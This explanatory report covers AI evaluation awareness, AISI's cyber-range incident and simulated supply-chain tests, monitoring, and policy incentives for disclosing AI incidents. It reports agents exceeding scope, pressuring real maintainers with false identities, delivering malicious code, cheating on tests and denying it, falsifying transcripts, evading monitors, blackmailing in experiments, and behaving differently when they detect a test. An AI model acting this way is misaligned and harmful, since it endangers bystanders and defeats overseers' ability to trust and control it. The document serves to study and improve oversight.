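Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before acting. Lemieux and Abouzeid use the term more narrowly, for behaviour that changes when a model infers that it is being tested. The rates below count only signs of recognition, and come from OpenAI's system card, which includes tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

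| Setting | Model | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same tests, same reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| The same tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replays of coding tasks from inside OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same replays | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

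The trend seems to be continuing. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. All such measurements miss cases where a model recognises an evaluation but doesn't write that down.

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

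There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive. It did so in about 55% of the runs in which it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, but in only about 7% of those in which it called the situation a test. The researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote, so something else might explain part of the difference. Anthropic tested the effect more directly in 2025 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved more often in some settings.

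In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate will be 5.5%, about half the 10% rate in real use. Researchers can leave out runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test, but this corrects the figure only if the model does so every time it recognises one.

A model that recognises a test might also behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI warns that a model may behave carelessly because it wrongly thinks it is in a toy environment. A high rate of evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to trust a result less, but it doesn't show whether the result is too high or too low.

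### Four days with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking skills of AI agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In late July 2026 it tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs, with access to the real internet. This let the agents download tools and brought the conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier.

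In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused the code. It also tried to persuade other real people to run harmful files. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

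On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within an hour. The agents' unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this kind of test. AISI then searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

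Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but had only about nine runs each. At 95% confidence, nine runs without such an action can't exclude a true rate of almost 30%. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

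Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in, these agents hadn't escaped from a sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access, and OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use it. They did have a list of the simulated networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going beyond its intended scope. However, AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

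### Repeating the failure in a simulation

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then tested for this behaviour without involving real people. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on. An AI model invented difficult hacking tasks in which the agent appeared to have internet access. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated everything the agent encountered, including websites and the people who maintained software projects.

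| | Live runs, July 2026 | Simulated test of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network the agent had to attack | Simulated | Simulated |
| Internet and maintainers | Real | Simulated by another AI model |
| Models | Seven, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Three from OpenAI |
| Usual starting point | The beginning of the task | A summary of earlier failed attempts |
| Size | 122 runs | 100 scenarios, with five runs of each |
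| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs | Tried to deliver malicious code in 6% of runs |

Astra reached the most severe stage, attempting to deliver malicious code to a project outside the test, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Nothing in the instructions suggested such an attack.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced unsanctioned actions. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble in early testing, Astra took unsanctioned actions on outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. Companies that deploy agents can easily add such a sentence, but the four remaining cases show that they shouldn't rely on it.

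A poor stand-in for the user may have contributed. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and always received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. A human supervisor might have said no. But companies also leave agents to work unattended, so this part of the simulation may be realistic.

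AISI's first round of testing, summarised in OpenAI's system card, had found such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI made the simulation more realistic after early testing, which may explain some of the rise to 29%. The two rounds also may not have counted exactly the same behaviour. Neither figure is a forecast of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's own test gave almost the opposite result. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never attacked it. In AISI's simulation, Astra behaved much worse than Sol. Perhaps Astra had learned to leave nearby systems alone, but not strangers on the internet. Someone who saw only OpenAI's test could have concluded that Astra wouldn't stray from its task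 when it got stuck. OpenAI cautions against reading that much into a result of zero, and its system card includes AISI's early findings.

Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness, a form of evaluation awareness, the main limitation of their results. They think it may have caused some of Astra's unsanctioned behaviour, because Astra sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If a model attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets.

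But live tests don't remove this doubt. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unsanctioned actions in earlier incidents. A maintainer who receives malicious code is in the same danger whether or not the agent believes he is real.

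### Did simulation miss what the live runs found?

The July runs can't show that simulation would have missed the failure. AISI's account describes a comparison between an old range and a new one, both with the internet on, but no runs in which the same models faced the same tasks with a simulated internet. The live internet may have made the difference, but so may the task's difficulty, the mistaken instructions or the choice of models. Bean's study is stronger evidence about stand-ins because it changed one thing at a time.

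The later simulation doesn't fill this gap. It left out Mythos 5, which had taken nearly all the unsanctioned actions in July. Sol's live result, one run in 35, is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 15%, so it doesn't conflict with the 6% in simulation. The two tests also counted different things, since AISI recorded any unsanctioned action in July but the 6% covers only attempts to deliver malicious code.

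AISI already had some warning from its routine tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), it announced on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. AISI defined cheating as taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. The routine tests had therefore revealed the tendency to cheat before anyone saw it directed at strangers, although they weren't pure simulations, because they commonly allowed internet access too. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough whether to keep allowing that access as models became more capable.

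The simulation of Astra also produced a broader range of behaviour than the July incident, and it did so before the model's public release. It gave a useful warning without causing trouble for any maintainer. However, AISI knew what to simulate because agents had already done similar things to real projects. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem.

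### How to test without injuring bystanders

Nobody can clear bystanders from the internet before testing an agent, the way the Navy clears ships from an area before firing a missile. The maintainer in the July runs, for example, hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. A more realistic version of that test would have exposed more people like him to harm, while a safer version might not have shown what the agents would do to them.

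AISI has responded by tightening internet access in its cyber ranges and building monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It switched the internet off when it later tested the Astra models on its hardest range, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that weren't interrupted.

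Those tests couldn't hurt anyone outside them, but they were also easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the simulated company had no real users and no security team to respond. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results are good evidence of technical skill, but they don't show whether an agent would get past a capable security team or how it would treat an innocent third party.

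Testers could use real people while keeping the consequences simulated. The participants in Bean's study weren't ill, and METR's maintainers reviewed code in private copies of their projects. AISI could recruit programmers who agree to receive suspicious requests from agents on a closed copy of a software site. This would cost more than having an AI model play the maintainers, but it would test how people respond, which is one of the least certain parts of the simulation.

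Developers can also test a new model by replaying real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work with earlier models. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn. Another AI model simulated the responses of the new model's tools. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without asking.

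Astra received 34 of these serious flags and Sol received 73. The difference was about the same when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra's rate was only 0.063%, but that would mean about 630 flags in a million tasks. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol in one category, searching for credentials.

Replay starts from real requests, so it depends less on a tester's imagination. To check realism, OpenAI showed another model each replay beside the original and asked which was real. That model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But replaying only the last turn may miss problems that build up over many turns. OpenAI's employees also use its models differently from the public, and old tasks can't include uses that people will invent for a more capable model.

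Staged release lets a small group use the model first. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use. It then restricted access for a time before making Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release.

A small stage protects the public mainly from common failures, because rare ones may not occur during it. By the rule of three, a stage needs about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in every 10,000, and someone still has to notice it.

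Developers use monitoring to notice failures that evaluations miss. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and in the public release. Its tests of this monitoring had mixed results. OpenAI expects that a monitor would catch many highly destructive actions even without reading the model's reasoning. But Astra's reasoning revealed its misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did, and Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to try. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

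A failure that first appears in a staged or monitored release may already have affected someone outside the company. By then the developer has customers and a larger release to protect, and it may be the only one that knows about the failure.

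## What would make early disclosure the better choice for an AI developer?

If only the developer knows about a failure, it can make the same calculation as the rocket-engine company. In that example, disclosing the late valve cost the company 30, while hiding it cost 20 on average (a 0.2 chance of losing 100). Disclosure would be the better choice if it cost less than 20, if the chance of exposure rose above 0.3, or if exposure cost more than 150.

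Most proposals for reforming AI incident reporting would change one of these numbers.

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbours and confidential channels | Lowers the cost of disclosing | Pilots' reports to NASA |
| Extra penalties for concealment | Raises the cost of exposure | Laws against obstructing regulators |
| Whistleblower protection | Raises the chance of exposure | California's SB 53 |
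| Outside investigations | Raises the chance that someone exposes a partial account | The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in |
| Embedded evaluators | Raises the chance of exposure | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
| Reports on fixed dates | Makes silence riskier | SB 53's quarterly summaries |
| Insurance | Could push any of them either way | Cyber insurance |
| Separating reporters from those who gain | Lowers what the person deciding would lose | NASA's role in aviation reporting |

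### Lowering the cost of coming forward

GovAI recommends that governments trial safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots. The evidence for such schemes comes mostly from aviation, where reports rose in the US and Denmark after the people filing them gained protection.

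Anonymity would probably protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have misheard an altitude, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a detailed report might identify its source. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine their reports as well as anonymise them. That would hide the source better, but some detail would be lost.

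Critics object that safe harbours can shield negligence. US aviation had this problem when an airline told its pilots to file a form whenever they might have broken a rule. A developer could similarly neglect its sandbox for months, report the resulting escape and claim protection. A safe harbour could exclude gross negligence and any failure that the developer had already reported but not fixed. To enforce the second exclusion, someone would need to check that reported failures had been fixed, which GovAI also recommends.

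Because a pardon can't restore lost sales, safe harbours should help most with failures that would bring a fine but drive away few customers.

Bommasani and colleagues also use "safe harbour" for protecting outside evaluators, who might otherwise risk legal action for testing a company's models. This kind of safe harbour makes a developer's failures more likely to be exposed, and it does not protect negligent developers.

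### When a candid report becomes evidence

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root causes and write after-action reports. Hoefer warns that such reports can also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, and the developer writes in its incident report that an engineer had warned about the missing safeguard in March. Other developers could learn a great deal from that sentence, but the developer's lawyer will want to leave it out because the hospital's lawyer would read it to the jury in a lawsuit.

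Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that incident reporting could lead to litigation. He also warns that disclosure mandates sometimes backfire and don't produce very useful information. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, argues that a company can defend itself better in litigation if its records show that it learned from reported incidents and made improvements.

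Both may be right, but about different companies. A record of a problem helps a company in court if the company fixed it, but is about the worst document a defendant can have if the company ignored it. Fear of lawsuits would then mostly discourage companies from reporting unfixed failures, the ones other people most need to know about.

In other fields, US law keeps some reports from being used in lawsuits but doesn't protect the facts behind them. Plaintiffs seeking damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a plane crash as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps the reports it requires out of court, but not a company's ordinary records.

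Under a similar rule for AI, the hospital could still demand the developer's logs and question the engineer. It might not know which logs to ask for, so the rule would put victims at some disadvantage. The disadvantage would be smaller for officials with the power to demand documents. California's attorney general, for example, has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of its incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*.

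### How large must the penalty for hiding be?

An opinion article in Independent Australia argues that rules on AI incidents should treat responsible reporting and concealment differently. A company that finds a problem, contains it, reports it promptly and corrects it should get credit for doing so. Penalising concealment more heavily than the failure itself follows the same idea, but the penalty for concealment may need to be far higher to make disclosure the better choice.

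Suppose the engine company also faces a fine of 20 for the failure, whether it reports the failure or someone else finds it. Disclosure now costs 50 (30 in lost orders and 20 in fines). If exposure also brings an extra penalty C for concealment, and no other costs, hiding costs q(20 + C) on average. The table shows how large C must be before disclosure is the better choice.

| | Chance of exposure 0.2 | Chance of exposure 0.5 |
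|---|---|---|
| The company pays the fine for the failure even if it reports | More than 230 | More than 80 |
| The regulator waives that fine for companies that report | More than 130 | More than 40 |

If the chance of exposure is low and there is no waiver, the penalty for concealment has to be more than eleven times the fine for the failure. Raising the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the necessary penalty more than a waiver does. California's maximum fine of $1 million would matter little to a developer planning a share offering worth billions.

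The law can also punish the person who hid the failure. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million people, and he had arranged to pay them $100,000 as if it were a reward for reporting a security flaw. He received three years' probation. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, thinks only consequences as serious as jail will work on AI companies.

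Personal penalties affect managers who expect to change jobs before a failure comes out. But one conviction isn't enough to tell whether other executives have become more candid. A heavy penalty for knowing concealment also gives managers another reason to avoid finding out about failures. It could discourage someone who has already kept quiet for two weeks from confessing, because she now has more to fear from doing so. Making the penalty grow with each week of silence would give her a reason to come forward late.

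### What whistleblowers can do

A failure is more likely to come out if many people know about it. If five employees know and each has an independent 10% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 employees it is 88%. Even modest protection for whistleblowers could therefore make exposure much more likely, but it also gives a company a reason to tell fewer people.

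SB 53's specific whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
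- a violation of the law's rules for frontier developers.

The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on the company's response.

These rules would not cover an engineer in the billing department who came across traces of a rogue agent. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reasonably believed she was reporting something illegal. Neither law lists newspapers among the recipients of protected reports.

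The catastrophic-risk test may also exclude many incidents that developers aren't required to report. An OpenAI safety researcher who wanted to tell the attorney general about the Hugging Face break-in might have struggled to show that it revealed a danger on that scale. She would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety framework, because that would have violated SB 53.

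A reward could make up for what an employee who owns shares might lose by speaking up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often share in money the government recovers, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards weren't generally available. The gap is large, though the industries differ in other ways and fraud isn't the same as an AI incident. Rewards can also attract weak or mistaken claims, which officials would have to sort through.

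Developers could also find it harder to hide incidents if outsiders could tell whose agent they were dealing with. GovAI recommends more reliable agent attribution. The Hugging Face break-in supports that recommendation, since OpenAI had little to gain from silence once investigators had found its server's address. But an agent that breaks its operator's rules might lose or fake its label, so attribution would probably work best if it didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

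### What METR could and couldn't check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, a slightly longer period than Fortune had reported. However, nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later.

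| Question | Could METR check it? |
|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | Mostly. About 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack, though the records missed a small part of the activity |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Largely, using about 1,300 transcripts. They seemed to want to understand how the test was scored more than to steal the answers |
| Were the transcripts accurate? | Partly. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated |
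| What had gone wrong in earlier training? | No, this was out of scope |
| How did agents later get into OpenAI's own systems? | No, this was out of scope |
| How did OpenAI investigate, and would its planned fixes work? | No, this was out of scope |
| Was OpenAI's own report correct? | No. METR didn't see it before publication |

The finding about motive shows the value of outside access, because earlier accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, had said that the agents were trying to get the answers. The repeated visits also helped. After METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set. Even then, the team had so much to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

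OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 in the published one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR also admits that it depends on good relationships with developers. Its staff worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their main findings. Investigators who hope to be invited back can treat a developer more gently without being asked to.

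A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator with as much access as the National Transportation Safety Board, under a legal requirement if necessary. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. GovAI now recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

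METR itself has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. It says this could take weeks or months, but that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

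An investigation that starts after disclosure can show that the developer's account was incomplete, but it can't uncover an incident the developer never mentioned. If investigators examine only disclosed incidents, the prospect of an investigation also discourages disclosure. Investigators could avoid rewarding silence by inspecting the logs of some developers that have reported nothing.

### Evaluators inside the company

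An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a longer period and may come across undisclosed incidents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators needed to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a six-member METR team with company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request removals only in limited categories, such as customer data, some details of model design and legally privileged information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can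 publicly describe the nature of any removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

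Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what outsiders can report. Six Apollo researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence prevents gossip from becoming a finding, but it also restricts the use of conversations, which are often how an outsider learns who knew about a failure and when.

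Some security specialists doubt that METR's six researchers are enough for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison of the researchers with the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. He says that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while METR's six will struggle just to keep up with the reading.

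He is probably right that six people will miss things, but they can still deter concealment if managers don't know which files the six will open. The arrangement is also voluntary, so it offers less reassurance about a developer with something to hide, which can decline to take part.

### Reports that arrive whether or not anything happened

If developers have to report only after an incident, each one decides whether an event qualifies. That question is harder to avoid if every developer has to report on a fixed date. A developer that knows about a failure must then either describe it or file a false report, and lying in a report is riskier than saying nothing. A report also attracts less suspicion when every competitor has to file one. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information now face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

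They also cite an argument from METR and others that regular reports would remove the pressure to rush a risk assessment just before a release. But companies may skip or weaken the assessments if the law sets no minimum requirements. Fixed dates also allow long delays. If reports are due every three months, a failure discovered the day after one report could go unreported for almost 13 weeks, and the developer could release a model in the meantime. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a brief notice soon after a serious event and provide the details later.

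### Should near misses be voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a May 2026 issue brief, it argued for narrow reporting duties that would generally leave near misses and less serious incidents to voluntary sharing. It warned that a broad duty would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also argued that companies would share less if sharing a near miss could trigger a legal duty to report it. The Forum objected to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause.

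The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed AI companies' incident reporting and found that the details of how the companies were using the agreement were unclear.

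The Forum represents companies that would have to report incidents, but its position isn't only self-interest. The Future Society, which wants a national database, also proposes mandatory reports for serious events and voluntary ones for near misses. However, near misses are the easiest failures to conceal. The Hugging Face break-in also fell below California's threshold, so a narrow duty can let the developer decide whether to report even a real attack.

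GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reports compulsory would fix this, but the Forum's warning about the volume of reports would then matter more. Arnold and Llerena suggest a reasonable compromise, in which developers would report very little information about a wide range of events and file demanding reports only for the worst. Developers could also submit a short form before they know the root cause. Regulators would still need staff to read the forms.

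### Why insurers might prefer less in writing

Insurance could encourage disclosure because insurers can refuse a claim if a customer hid an important fact or reported a loss too late. This gives a developer a reason to tell its insurer, although the insurer might not tell anyone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore proposes a shared incident database for the industry and would make structured forensic reports a condition of settling major claims. Its contributors include many insurers, and its lead author works for a company that insures AI, so they stand to benefit from a larger role for insurance.

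Medicine provides an encouraging precedent. The Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and used it to improve practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. It used only claims that had already ended, so a candid account could no longer affect the payment. But AI changes so quickly that lessons from claims may be out of date by the time the claims close.

While a claim is open, the insurer and its customer both benefit if nobody writes down evidence of negligence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the result, drawing on interviews with lawyers, insurers and investigators. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a cyberattack so they can invoke legal privilege, which keeps certain communications out of court. To protect that privilege, some tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to produce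 a final report at all.

The same practice could weaken embedded evaluation at Anthropic, since Anthropic can remove privileged information from METR's reports. Privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, so METR could still work from the original logs. It would have more trouble if the only analysis of an incident was in a lawyer's memo. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends changing liability and discovery rules so that companies gain less by hiding or destroying incident data.

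For now, insurers have limited influence over whether AI developers disclose incidents early. Most cover for AI agents comes from policies that weren't written with AI in mind, and some insurers are adding exclusions.

### Separating the reporter from the reward

A developer could also let someone who gains almost nothing from a release decide whether to report an incident. It might appoint an incident officer with a fixed salary and no shares, who answers to directors with no part in setting release dates. The officer would receive monitoring alerts directly and could notify an affected company without asking the people who run the product.

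An officer with no stake in the product would still depend on colleagues who own shares to explain what the alerts mean, and they might keep things from her, as project staff did with auditors. As Levitt and Snyder's model implies, a fixed salary would also remove some of her reason to work hard. She might report too much, although that is less harmful than hiding a break-in.

No AI developer appears to have separated the two roles in this way. Under OpenAI's disclosure framework, the company's own teams classify cases and its senior leaders hear appeals. Anthropic's rule against holding equity applies to outside evaluators. The company also set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in it and can choose some of its directors, but they are far removed from the engineers who first see an agent behave strangely.
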